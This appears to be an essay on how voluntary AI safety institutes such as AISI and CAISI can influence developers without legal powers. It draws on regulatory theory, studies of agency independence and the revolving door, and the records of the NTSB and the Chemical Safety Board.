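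Suppose a voluntary testing agreement costs a developer £2 million a year, and a law on the same subject would cost it £10 million. If the developer thinks that refusing would raise the chance of a law by 30 percentage points, refusal has an expected cost of £3 million, so it signs. If an election brings in a government that dislikes regulation and that increase drops to 10 points, refusal has an expected cost of only £1 million, and the agreement is no longer worth keeping, even if the institute's staff and methods haven't changed.

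A credible threat of legislation does not always work. Niclas Meyer studied self-regulation in intermodal transport, which moves freight by a combination of ship, rail and road. The European Commission threatened to legislate, and the industry found the threat very credible. EU institutions also had a comparatively high degree of control over the private process. The threat still failed to produce the expected result. Free riding can cause this in any industry, since each company may hope that the others will do enough to prevent legislation. Meyer's case does not show whether voluntary cooperation can succeed without a threat.

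The best-known advice on how to use threats is the enforcement pyramid. John Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* puts persuasion at the base, where most regulatory work should happen. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then prosecutes, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. It softens its approach again once the company starts to comply. A second pyramid applies to whole industries, starting with self-regulation and rising to detailed rules with automatic punishment.

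Braithwaite's central claim is that persuasion, at the bottom of the pyramid, depends on the severe sanctions at the top. Companies listen to persuasion because they know what could follow, so removing those sanctions makes it less likely to succeed. A single drastic sanction is a weak substitute for a range of sanctions. If a regulator can only take a television station off the air, for example, nobody expects it to do so except for an extraordinary offence.

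A classification of 96 Australian regulators by their enforcement behaviour produced a cluster that Braithwaite called "benign big guns", which had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, and the Broadcasting Tribunal could revoke licences, yet a lawyer for a consumer group described the tribunal's method as "regulation by raised eyebrows". Braithwaite acknowledged that the data could not establish which agencies achieved their goals. The pattern is therefore consistent with his theory, but also with powerful agencies having grown too friendly with their industries.

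The EU AI Act comes close to Braithwaite's pyramid, with steps that run from a structured dialogue to a fine or a recall. AISI has only the base of the pyramid and would depend on ministers for anything stronger. The theory therefore implies that developers will cooperate with AISI while it suits them and exploit the arrangement when it does not. In the US, the export controls that the Commerce Department applied to Mythos and Fable look like the single drastic sanction that Braithwaite considered hard to use. The department used it anyway, which may have made later threats more believable.

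Braithwaite asked whether an agency could bluff and left the question to fieldwork. AISI has little room to bluff because its founding paper disclaims regulatory powers, but a minister could hint at a law that the government had no intention of passing. Whether officials should use such hints is a separate dispute about legitimacy.

John Braithwaite believed that most companies obey the law most of the time because it is the law, and that heavy use of punishment destroys this goodwill. Valerie Braithwaite applied the pyramid to tax collection in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (2007). She argued that a tax authority people regard as legitimate can usually succeed through persuasion and education, although taxpayers still know that it could use coercion. An institute's request has no legal force, so it can appeal to a company's sense of responsibility but not to its habit of obeying the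 law.

A tougher last resort does not always help. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites research finding that nonviolent resistance to governments was twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and concludes that the "benign big gun" fails as a general theory of social action. That research concerns violence, so it is weaker evidence against threatening fines.

### Information and reputation

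Majone (1997), in *The New European Agencies*, was more optimistic about agencies without powers. The EU had created several whose main job was to provide information and work with other institutions. He argued that these agencies, though seemingly "doomed to play an auxiliary role", could develop a form of regulation based on information, and that this often works better than direct regulation.

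An agency without legal powers can shape a decision by influencing people other than the decision-maker. If an institute publishes a test in which a model helped an untrained person break into a hospital network, a hospital might choose another supplier, an insurer might raise its prices and a journalist might call the developer. The developer would then have a new commercial reason to fix the model, even though no official had threatened it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, the institute could achieve its effect by telling only the developer.

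Majone argued that information changes behaviour only if people believe it, which depends on the agency's reputation. He thought membership of an international network would help protect that reputation, because an agency that distorts its findings to suit its own government would lose standing with its counterparts abroad and find it harder to work with them again. If he is right, CAISI gave up much of its potential influence over customers and the public when it stopped publishing its research.

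The EU's agencies have since provided some support for the argument. EU case law from 1958 prevents them from taking decisions that involve political discretion, so the European Medicines Agency can only make recommendations to the Commission, which decides. Rimkutė (2021), in *European Union agencies*, reports that by February 2021 the agency had recommended three Covid-19 vaccines and the Commission had directly followed its advice each time. The Commission also relies heavily on the European Food Safety Authority's opinions when deciding whether to allow controversial substances.

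The vaccine decisions are good evidence that governments will follow expert advice without any threat, since the European Medicines Agency cannot punish the Commission. They are much weaker evidence about companies, because a vaccine maker deals with the agency to get the authorisation it needs to sell its product in Europe, and AI developers need no such authorisation from AISI or CAISI. The decisions also provide little evidence of how much difference the advice made, because the Commission had strong reasons of its own to approve vaccines during a pandemic.

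The political scientist Daniel Carpenter centred his account of the US Food and Drug Administration on reputation. Busuioc and Rimkutė (2019), in *The promise of bureaucratic reputation approaches for the EU regulatory state*, explain the theory and apply it to European agencies. An agency's reputation is its audiences' belief that it can do something nobody else can. Those audiences may include politicians, companies, scientists and the press. If enough of them value the agency, a politician who overrides it will suffer politically, so it receives deference beyond its formal powers.

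Carpenter separates four aspects of reputation. An AI institute's technical reputation would depend on whether its tests are sound, and its reputation for performance on whether it finds serious flaws in time for someone to act. Its procedural reputation would depend on whether it treats rival developers alike, and its moral reputation on whom it protects and whether it shows concern for those its decisions harm. The same change can improve an agency's reputation with one audience and damage it with another. When ministers removed bias from AISI's remit in 2025, they may have made the institute more credible to security officials and less credible to civil rights groups.

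An agency's reputation can also suffer when its work is sound. The European Food Safety Authority and the International Agency for Research on Cancer reached conflicting conclusions about whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. The cancer agency had no power over the food authority, and several national regulators later upheld the food authority's view. But Busuioc and Rimkutė recount that the public disagreement led to accusations of undue influence and an investigation by the European Parliament. An AI institute could face the same trouble if a respected laboratory contradicted one of its evaluations.

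Over time, a good reputation can give an agency influence beyond its mandate. Rimkutė cites research finding that some EU agencies had gained more autonomy than their mandates gave them, and an argument that politicians use their formal controls less against an agency with powerful supporters. Carpenter's main case, the Food and Drug Administration, is less helpful for understanding AISI because the FDA can keep a medicine off the American market. Its reputation developed alongside a power that any drug company had reason to fear.

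### Whether influence can last without a threat

According to the shadow-of-hierarchy account, if a government credibly promised not to legislate on AI for ten years, developers would begin to drop their more expensive commitments, probably as each agreement came up for renewal. The other theories give no reason to expect a sudden change as long as the institute keeps its access, credibility and supporters, but their predictions differ for other events. The predictions below are inferences from the theories, which were not developed with AI institutes in mind.

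| Event, if nothing else changes | Aghion and Tirole's model | Threat of law | Regulation by information | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government rules out new laws | Little effect | Costly cooperation declines | Little effect | Little effect |
| The institute loses early access to models | Influence falls at once | Little effect while the threat remains | Influence falls as published findings become dated | Influence falls slowly |
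| The institute stops publishing but still briefs developers | Little effect | Little effect | Influence through customers and the public falls | Influence falls as audiences lose sight of its work |
| Officials are caught altering test results | Influence falls if developers can't check the results themselves | Little effect | Influence falls sharply | Influence falls sharply |

Threats can also make it harder to gather information. A threat gives a developer a reason to sign an agreement, but a developer that fears what officials will do with its information also has a reason to reveal as little as the agreement allows. An institute might therefore sign more agreements but learn less. A better measure than the number of agreements would be whether testers get the model early, with its safeguards removed and enough time to work on it.

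Even a long list of small repairs cannot settle the disagreement, because all of these theories predict that a developer will fix an easy flaw when someone points it out. A more useful case would be a developer that delayed a release on an institute's private advice and lost several weeks of sales, in a country that had ruled out legislation, while its competitors carried on as before. That would be strong evidence against the view that costly cooperation needs a threat. Pressure from customers could not explain the delay either, because the advice was private. If the developer privately agreed that its AI model was dangerous, Aghion and Tirole's theory would explain the delay. If the developer disagreed but thought it unwise to be seen defying the institute should the advice leak, reputation would be the better explanation.

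The opposite case would be a country where a bill failed but the institute kept its staff, access and standing. If developers then cut testing time or stopped making expensive changes, they had probably been cooperating because of the threat of legislation. Canada came close to being such a case when its proposed AI law lapsed, but its institute was only two months old and had little influence to lose.

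It is hard to separate the effect of an institute's good advice from the effect of a threat of regulation, because large developers sell in many countries. A company may cooperate with AISI in London partly to prepare for questions from the EU AI Office. Even if British ministers ruled out a law of their own, developers would still have a regulator to consider. In the US, they would still have to consider export controls even if testing stayed voluntary. A researcher would have to look for changes that only the institute had asked for and that no regulator elsewhere was likely to require.

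## Statistical studies of agency independence and staff movement

The AI institutes are too new and too few for statistical study, but researchers have spent decades comparing older agencies, mainly central banks and the regulators of markets such as energy, telecoms and finance. They mostly measured independence, an agency's freedom from political interference. Legal independence is the protection the statute provides, such as a fixed term for the agency's head. Actual independence is how freely the agency operates in practice. The gap between the two resembles the gap between mandate and influence, and researchers can quantify both kinds of independence.

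### Central banks

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scores central bank laws in up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. It rates 16 features of each law from 0 to 1 and combines them into an index. Limits on lending to the government make up half of the index, and protections for the governor, such as a long term and restrictions on dismissal, make up a fifth. The rest covers the bank's role in making policy and the priority its charter gives to stable prices.

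They then compared the index with the number of times the governor changed. A government that replaces governors often can choose people who will do what it wants, and a governor who expects to be gone within a year has little reason to plan further ahead. In their figures for five countries in the 1980s, the law and turnover had little to do with each other.

| Country | Legal independence (0 to 1) | Changes of governor per year | Average annual inflation (log points) |
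|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.10 | 3 |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 1.00 | 143 |
| Iceland | 0.34 | 0.00 | 32 |
| United Kingdom | 0.27 | 0.10 | 7 |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.30 | 3 |

Log points are close to percentages when inflation is low, but 143 log points means prices roughly quadrupled each year. On paper, Argentina's central bank was more independent than the Bank of England, and its governor had a four-year legal term. By tradition, however, the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and the average governor stayed about a year.

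Across all the countries, the rank correlation between the legal index and turnover was 0.000. Longer legal terms of office were associated with slightly lower turnover, but the regression explained only about 7% of the variation.

Turnover is also a crude measure of independence, because a governor who always agrees with the government may keep the job for decades. Iceland kept the same governor throughout the 1980s and still had high inflation. Cukierman and colleagues therefore also sent a questionnaire to monetary policy specialists, and got usable answers for 23 countries. The answers matched the legal index only loosely, and only in the industrial countries.

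Cukierman and colleagues found that greater legal independence of the central bank predicted lower inflation in industrial countries. In developing countries, legal independence did not predict inflation, but turnover of central bank governors did. To keep a few extreme cases from dominating, they measured inflation by the share of its value that money loses in a year, D = π/(1 + π), where π is the inflation rate. Inflation of 100% therefore counts as 0.5. In industrial countries, a legal index 0.4 higher was associated with a yearly loss about 2.4 percentage points smaller. In developing countries, changing the governor every two years instead of every five was associated with a yearly loss about 8.4 points larger.

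For industrial countries, the limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole result, and the governor's legal protections, the bank's policy role and its stated objectives added nothing significant. A rule about what the government could demand from the bank seems to have mattered more than rules about the governor's job. By analogy, a duty to publish test results might protect an AI institute better than a fixed term for its director, though evidence about inflation is weak support for a claim about AI institutes.

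High inflation in one decade predicted more changes of central bank governor in the next, and frequent changes predicted more inflation later. Part of the link between low central bank independence and high inflation therefore probably comes from governments losing patience with banks that had already failed to control prices.

### European regulators

Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, compared 16 regulators in ten western European countries. He used fuzzy-set analysis, a method for finding conditions that are necessary or sufficient for an outcome. Each agency has a score from 0 to 1 for how far it belongs to a set, such as "legally independent" or "independent in practice". If legal independence were sufficient for independence in practice, every agency would score at least as high in practice as on paper, and if it were necessary, none would score higher in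 practice.

An agency that scores 0.7 for legal independence and 0.3 for independence in practice counts against sufficiency, and one that scores 0.4 and 0.8 counts against necessity. Researchers usually allow for small exceptions by calculating how closely the whole sample fits. For sufficiency, they add up the lower of each agency's two scores and divide the sum by the total of the legal scores. A perfect fit would give 1, and these two agencies would give (0.3 + 0.4)/(0.7 + 0.4), or about 0.64.

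Maggetti found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, name exceptions in both directions. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms agency were less independent in practice than on paper.

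His measure of actual independence from politicians included how often staff moved between politics and the agency, how often the two sides were in contact, whether appointments were partisan, and how much politicians influenced the budget. A separate set of measures for independence from the regulated firms included staff moves and contacts between the agency and the firms, as well as board members' outside professional activities.

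Gilardi and Maggetti also fitted a straight line to the 16 regulators' scores for legal and practical independence from politicians. A slope of 1 would mean that each extra point of legal independence came with an extra point in practice, and a slope of 0 would mean that it came with no change. The estimate was 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.55 to 1.3. Because this range includes both 0 and 1, the data cannot rule out either possibility. They show that legal independence does not guarantee practical independence, but not that it has no effect.

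Older agencies were more independent of politicians, as were agencies with strong legal protection where there were also several "veto players", meaning parties or institutions that must agree before the government can act. The regulators most independent of firms participated intensively in European networks, which supply expertise and allies. This fits Majone's expectation that international networks would help agencies protect their reputations.

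Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, were more positive about the law. They collected the tenures of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 countries. For each agency, they calculated the turnover of chief executives and the share of changes of government that were followed by a change of chief executive within six months. They combined these into a measure of actual independence and compared it with a legal index, controlling for factors such as the country's rule of law and number of veto players.

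Legal independence had a statistically significant but modest effect on actual independence. Raising legal independence by one standard deviation, a typical gap between agencies, raised actual independence by around 0.2 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.82. A one-standard-deviation improvement in the rule of law, about the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, raised it by roughly 0.5. Hanretty and Koop calculated that for Greece's financial markets regulator to become as independent as BaFin, Greece would have to match Norway on the rule of law and also give the regulator nearly the strongest legal protection in the sample.

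### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. Maggetti tested whether legal protection is necessary or sufficient for independence in practice, while Hanretty and Koop estimated its average effect. Legal protection could increase independence on average without being necessary or sufficient for it, just as seat belts reduce road deaths even though some people survive without one and others die wearing one.

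The estimated effect of legal independence also relies on the adjustments for other factors being right. Before Hanretty and Koop made them, the correlation between legal and actual independence across their 87 agencies was only 0.03. This is probably because governments often give regulators strong legal protection where they would otherwise have the least. Gilardi had earlier found that countries with fewer veto players wrote more independence into their statutes. The typical regulator scored over 0.6 for legal independence in Italy and under 0.3 in Germany. A simple comparison of an Italian regulator with a German one could make legal protection look ineffective, even if both would be less independent without it.

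Finally, the two studies measured different things. A statute that sets a six-year term may keep the chief executive in office longer even if a minister regularly gives them instructions. Hanretty and Koop thought this was a minor problem, because few items in their legal index concerned appointment or dismissal and many chief executives had left early anyway. Their result is somewhat fragile, though. When they counted changes of chief executive within nine or twelve months of a new government instead of six, the effect of the law narrowly missed the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance.

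On average, legal protection probably makes agencies slightly more independent in practice, but has less effect than a country's general respect for the law. One cannot infer how independent a particular agency is from its legal protection.

### Appointing allies to protected jobs

Governments can also work around an agency's legal independence by appointing political allies to lead it. In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, Ennser-Jedenastik (2015) studied about 700 senior appointments to more than 100 regulators in 16 western European countries between 1996 and 2013. He found ties to a governing party, such as having stood for election or worked for a minister, among 14% of appointees in the least legally independent fifth of agencies and 35% in the most independent fifth.

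The pattern held after he adjusted for the agency's size and age, the type of job, and the country. With these factors at typical values, the estimated chance that an appointee had ties to the government rose from 3% at the bottom of the legal scale to 26% at the top. He suggests that politicians who cannot instruct an agency try to put a like-minded person in charge of it. Chief executives were more likely than other senior appointees to have party ties, which fits that explanation.

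This finding makes Hanretty and Koop's measure harder to interpret, because an agency will score as independent if its chief executive shares the government's views and serves a full term without any pressure. A party tie does not prove that an appointee obeys the party, however, and some appointees presumably disappointed their patrons.

More recent American evidence suggests that the effect of legal protection depends on the political climate. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rules that protected members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, from removal. *Testing the Independence Hypothesis* (Jones, Lindley and Smith, 2025) used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change at an affected agency with the change elsewhere over the same period. It found no sign of more early departures in the first eight years after the ruling,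 but from June 2018 to March 2023 the risk of an early departure was almost five times what it would otherwise have been (373% higher).

Their explanation is that legal protection is redundant while both parties want an agency left alone, but starts to matter once they compete to control it. In ProMarket, the three describe the earlier restraint as a bipartisan norm that polarisation has since weakened. One agency cannot establish a general rule, and something else could have changed at the audit regulator around 2018. But the result suggests that years without political interference do not show that an unprotected body is secure. No statute protects CAISI's director, so the director's job security depends entirely on political restraint.

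### Staff who move between agencies and firms

An agency that is independent of politicians can still become too close to the firms it oversees. Economists have studied this through the "revolving door", the movement of staff between agencies and industry. They have two main hypotheses about how the prospect of an industry job affects officials.

Two hypotheses assume that officials want a job outside government, but they predict opposite behaviour. The first is that an official may work harder to demonstrate skill. For example, a law firm that defends companies against the government wants lawyers who know how to win such cases, and a record of winning them is the best evidence. The second is that an official may go easy on a possible employer to win favour.

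In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, across 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. On average, lawyers who went on to private law firms had enforced the rules more aggressively. This supports the view that lawyers attract private employers by showing skill, but the comparison can't fully separate their motives from their talent, because the ablest lawyers may both win more cases and receive more job offers.

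*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other prospective employers. The patents were also of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them. Firms hiring the most able examiners would not explain this pattern, since an able examiner has no obvious reason to approve weaker applications from a future employer.

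The difference may lie in who benefits from leniency. A law firm can admire a lawyer who beat its client last year, because the lawyer will soon be working on the firm's side. An examiner's favourable decision is immediately useful to the prospective employer, and few people outside the office will notice that it was generous.

The revolving door between AI safety institutes and developers could make an institute better at finding flaws but more reluctant to say how serious they are. Suppose a tester at an institute finds a way round a new model's filters in three hours, after the developer's own staff had failed for a month. The developer would have good reason to hire that tester, so the job market is likely to reward skill at finding flaws. Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable is more a matter of judgment, and a tester who hopes for a job at the company may be tempted to choose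 milder wording.

### Four cases from the AI bodies

Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. Transformer cites him as evidence that the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. CAISI tests OpenAI's models, so a sceptic could call his career a conflict of interest. There is no public evidence that he has treated OpenAI gently or harshly. The two studies are also of little use in judging his case, because they examine how officials behave when they hope for a job in industry. He moved from industry into government, and an old loyalty or grievance might affect behaviour differently.

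The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI in April 2026. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, also citing the Post, reports that the White House acted after realising where he had worked.

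Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) gives a milder version, in which the Commerce Department was still bringing Burns on board when it chose Chris Fall instead, and an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. The accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job and on who made the decision, but in both he was gone within days. Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, did not last long either. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 20 July that he had resigned and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would act in his place.

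If the Post is right, the White House treated a past employer as disqualifying in itself. Burns had no time to favour Anthropic or to be hard on it. A government may reasonably worry about such ties, but a strict rule against them would exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models, because they learned to do it at the companies that build them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the agency would gain distance from firms but be less likely to learn anything useful. The focus on Anthropic also suggests a political motive, since a general concern about industry ties would have applied to OpenAI as well, and the reports mention only Anthropic.

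Jade Leung is both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, and neither role is at a company. Maggetti's index would count frequent contact with politicians, and staff who move between politics and the agency, as signs of weak independence. Yet her double role plausibly gave AISI's findings a more direct route to the prime minister than any statute could. However, an adviser who helps choose the government's AI policy may find it awkward if her own institute's tests undermine that policy.

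In early September 2026, Anthropic appointed Matt Clifford, who had earlier been the prime minister's AI adviser, to a global lobbying role. Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, and he intended to stay there. Anthropic said he would recuse himself from any ARIA business that involved the company, under an arrangement with the business department.

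Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, told the AI minister on 4 September that this created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made and how it would stop Clifford from sharing commercially valuable information he learned at ARIA. She also asked whether some conflicts were too serious for recusal to resolve. Clifford had resigned from ARIA by 7 September.

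After Matt Clifford resigned, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, wrote to the business secretary to ask when Clifford had disclosed the job and what the arrangement had contained. In the letter, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he also asked the government to publish its assessment and to say whether it would review its rules on such moves. Byrne complained that the department had not told his committee about the resignation.

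The risk at ARIA was that a company's lobbyist would help oversee public research, much of it on AI, and would know about projects before the company's competitors did. ARIA does not test or regulate Anthropic's models, so the case is not evidence of lenient testing. Neither letter alleges that Clifford misused anything. But his departure within days suggests that recusal was hard to defend in public, even though the department had apparently accepted it.

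### Why nobody can run these tests on AI institutes

Four cases can illustrate the hypotheses but can't test them, and a statistical test is difficult because there are so few institutes. With ten agencies, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.21 for the 87 agencies in Hanretty and Koop's sample. If the law has the modest effect they found, a study of ten institutes would almost certainly miss it. One unusual country could also easily produce a strong correlation in so small a group.

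No statute gives the head of AISI or CAISI a fixed term, so researchers also can't compare a protected institute with an unprotected one. Turnover rates are unhelpful over such short periods. Two directors left CAISI within about three months in 2026, an annual rate of about eight, compared with less than one at Argentina's central bank. The CAISI rate is almost meaningless because one long-serving director would lower it sharply.

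Findings about older agencies may not apply to AI safety institutes. Hanretty and Koop studied bodies that held public authority and did not answer to ministers through the normal chain of command. AISI and CAISI are both part of government departments, so they would not have qualified for the sample.

Studying the revolving door is more promising, because it requires many decisions rather than many agencies. The SEC and patent studies each covered one organisation. In principle, a researcher could check whether testers at one institute were milder, across several hundred findings, about companies that later hired them. The researcher would need to know who tested each model, what they found and where they worked next. CAISI's 40 or so evaluations would make a small sample, and outsiders have seen few of them.

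### Independence from ministers and influence over firms

Even a perfect measure of independence would not show how much an agency changes what companies do. Britain's Financial Services Authority, for example, was independent both on paper and in practice, according to Gilardi and Maggetti, and had more than 2,500 staff and important legal powers. It still failed to prevent the financial crisis, and critics blamed its "light-touch" approach to the banks.

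Independence can help an agency to influence legislation. Maggetti later examined how finance and competition regulators in the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland took part in drafting laws in their fields. Only agencies that were independent of politicians in practice played the most central role. Gilardi and Maggetti suggest this is partly because part-time legislators with few resources prefer to involve an independent regulator early, since it could cause them trouble later. AISI seems to influence policy through closeness to government instead, relying on people who already work beside the prime minister. Unlike the Swiss regulators, it has no legal authority of its own, so this closeness may be the best substitute available to it.

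Independence from ministers does not guarantee independence from companies either. Gilardi and Maggetti argue that an agency cannot serve two masters, so one that depends heavily on politicians should be fairly independent of the firms it regulates. The AI institutes do not fit that rule well, because they depend on ministers for money and on developers for models, and either side can withdraw what it provides. A statute could protect an institute's director from the minister and still leave its testers dependent on developers for new models.

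## Historical cases in which information mattered more than legal powers

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, has a legal right to evidence, whereas AI testers rely on companies' goodwill. The board cannot order an airline, a manufacturer or a regulator to change anything, but Congress required the Department of Transportation to answer its recommendations by a deadline. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had nearly the opposite problem when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, because it could refuse the aircraft but relied on Boeing for information.

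### The National Transportation Safety Board

Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation, then made it a separate agency in 1974. The department regulates transport and runs air traffic control through the Federal Aviation Administration, so an investigation may find the department at fault. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* quotes Congress's view that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from every other agency. The president nominates the board's five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms.

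Title 49 of the U.S. Code allows National Transportation Safety Board investigators to inspect and test aircraft parts and "do anything necessary to conduct an investigation". The board can also subpoena witnesses and documents. When it sends the transportation secretary a recommendation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The reply must include a timetable for anything the department plans to adopt and reasons for anything it refuses. The board publishes both the recommendation and the reply. Airlines and manufacturers also receive recommendations, but this duty to reply does not apply to them.

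The 90-day deadline is for an answer, and action can take much longer. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page, closing a recommendation usually takes several years. An order from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), in force since July, gives its agencies only 30 days to answer urgent recommendations. The agencies must also meet with the board at least quarterly and report serious disagreements, including disputes over cost, to the secretary's policy office. The department's leaders should therefore learn of a refusal by the FAA, though they might not overrule it.

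### What an 82% acceptance rate means

By its own count, the NTSB has issued more than 15,700 recommendations and closed more than 13,000. Recipients implemented 82% of those closed. The board itself judges whether a recipient did what it asked, did more, or took an acceptable alternative, and it counts all three as acceptance. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives a rate between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. A rate that steady is probably cumulative, in which case one bad year would hardly affect it.

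The rate excludes open recommendations, even those the recipient has effectively refused. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to the department's agencies and the Coast Guard were open with replies the board considered unacceptable. Counting all of them as refusals would lower the overall rate only to about 81%.

The FAA's record is worse than average. In 2025 the board closed nine recommendations to the FAA as accepted and six as not accepted, an acceptance rate of 60%. For all other recipients, the figures were 104 and six, or about 95%. Another 60 recommendations to the FAA were open with unacceptable replies. One year is a small sample, but the Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air*, an analysis with the broadcaster InvestigateTV of recommendations since 2000, describes a similar problem. Nearly a quarter of those to the FAA had either ended in what the board called unacceptable action or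 been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. The overall average probably combines many requests that cost the recipient little with a smaller number of expensive rules that only a regulator can make.

Some changes happen before the board recommends anything. The board recorded 356 of these "safety actions" in 2025. After a light rail vehicle in Norristown, Pennsylvania, hit the barrier at the end of the track, the operator worked with investigators and cut the approach speed from 15 miles per hour to 5. AISI's work with developers on their safeguards is similar. In both cases it is hard to decide who deserves the credit, and the board's definition of a safety action can include steps that a company began independently of the investigation.

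### A recommendation the FAA refused for years

Aircraft in crowded American airspace must carry ADS-B Out, equipment that broadcasts their position, but not ADS-B In, which shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. In 2008, while the FAA was writing a rule that covered only ADS-B Out, the NTSB began pressing for ADS-B In. It pressed for ADS-B In again in 2021, for commuter and charter flights, after investigating a collision between two sightseeing planes in Ketchikan, Alaska.

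The Air Current followed the correspondence between the FAA and the board. The FAA agreed that such systems contributed to safety but preferred voluntary adoption, because a rule could "take several years". The board objected in 2022. Almost a year and a half later, the FAA replied that its existing requirements were adequate and that it would not add to them. It repeated this position in 2024.

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines flight and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board. In *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation*, Homendy (2026), chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, told senators that ADS-B In would have alerted the airliner's pilots 59 seconds before the collision, instead of 19.5. It would have given the helicopter's pilots 48 seconds' warning, but they received no alert. Medill on the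 Hill reported that, by Senator Ted Cruz's count, this was the 18th time the board had requested ADS-B In.

The FAA wrote in May 2026 that it "will initiate rulemaking". In November, Congress reached an agreement to require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft, according to *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate after deadly American Airlines-Black Hawk* (Funk, 2026). Negotiators had not settled the rules for military aircraft, and Congress had not yet passed the bill.

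The duty to reply did not produce a rule in time, but it forced the FAA to put its refusals in writing, and the victims' families, the pilots' union and sympathetic senators could cite them afterwards. The deaths probably mattered more than the letters, though, because the same letters had had little effect before the crash. Similarly, the board first called for collision avoidance systems after a 1969 accident that killed 83 people, and Homendy told the senators that it took two decades and an act of Congress to get them.

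### The Chemical Safety Board's harder history

Congress created the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) through the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act and modeled it on the NTSB. The CSB has no power to regulate or fine, but it can subpoena evidence, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Labor Department have 180 days to answer its recommendations.

Congress had become frustrated with how other agencies investigated chemical disasters. A former official of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told WTOP News that OSHA and the EPA mainly look for broken rules, while the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) also looks for causes that no rule covers (*Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*, 2026). In 2010, a toxic leak at a DuPont plant in Belle, West Virginia, killed a worker. The board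 traced the leak to postponed maintenance, a lack of planning and poor communication between operators.

A running count on the Chemical Safety Board's website gives its record on recommendations.

| | NTSB | CSB |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations issued | More than 15,700 | 1,061 |
| Share closed | About 83% | 88% |
| Share of closed ones that recipients implemented | 82% | Not in the running count |
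| Deadline for federal regulators to reply | 90 days | 180 days |
| Board members | 4, with one vacancy (2025 annual report) | 2 (August 2026) |

The CSB's 88% is the share of its recommendations that the board has closed for any reason, so the right comparison is with the NTSB's 83%, which is close. Neither figure measures how many recommendations recipients adopted. WTOP News reports that companies, trade associations and state regulators later adopted many of the CSB's recommendations, but this does not establish an acceptance rate.

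The two boards differ much more in how secure they are. Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board Amid Longview Disaster* reports that President Trump has repeatedly proposed eliminating the CSB's funding since his first term. Congress refused each time, but it has held the budget at $14.4 million since 2023 while inflation has reduced its value. The board has never had more than about 50 employees.

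On 26 May 2026, a tank at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, imploded and killed 11 people. The CSB began investigating within a day. The House Appropriations Committee was then considering cutting the CSB's budget to about $8.2 million, but KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026) reported that a House committee had approved $14 million instead. The disaster may have prevented the cut, but an agency can't rely on a recent disaster to protect its budget.

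The White House argues that the CSB should be abolished because it duplicates the work of the EPA and OSHA. Overlap alone does not explain why the CSB is under threat, because the Transportation Department also has authority to investigate accidents and nobody treats that as a reason to close the NTSB. The two boards' legal powers are also too similar to explain much of the difference in their standing.

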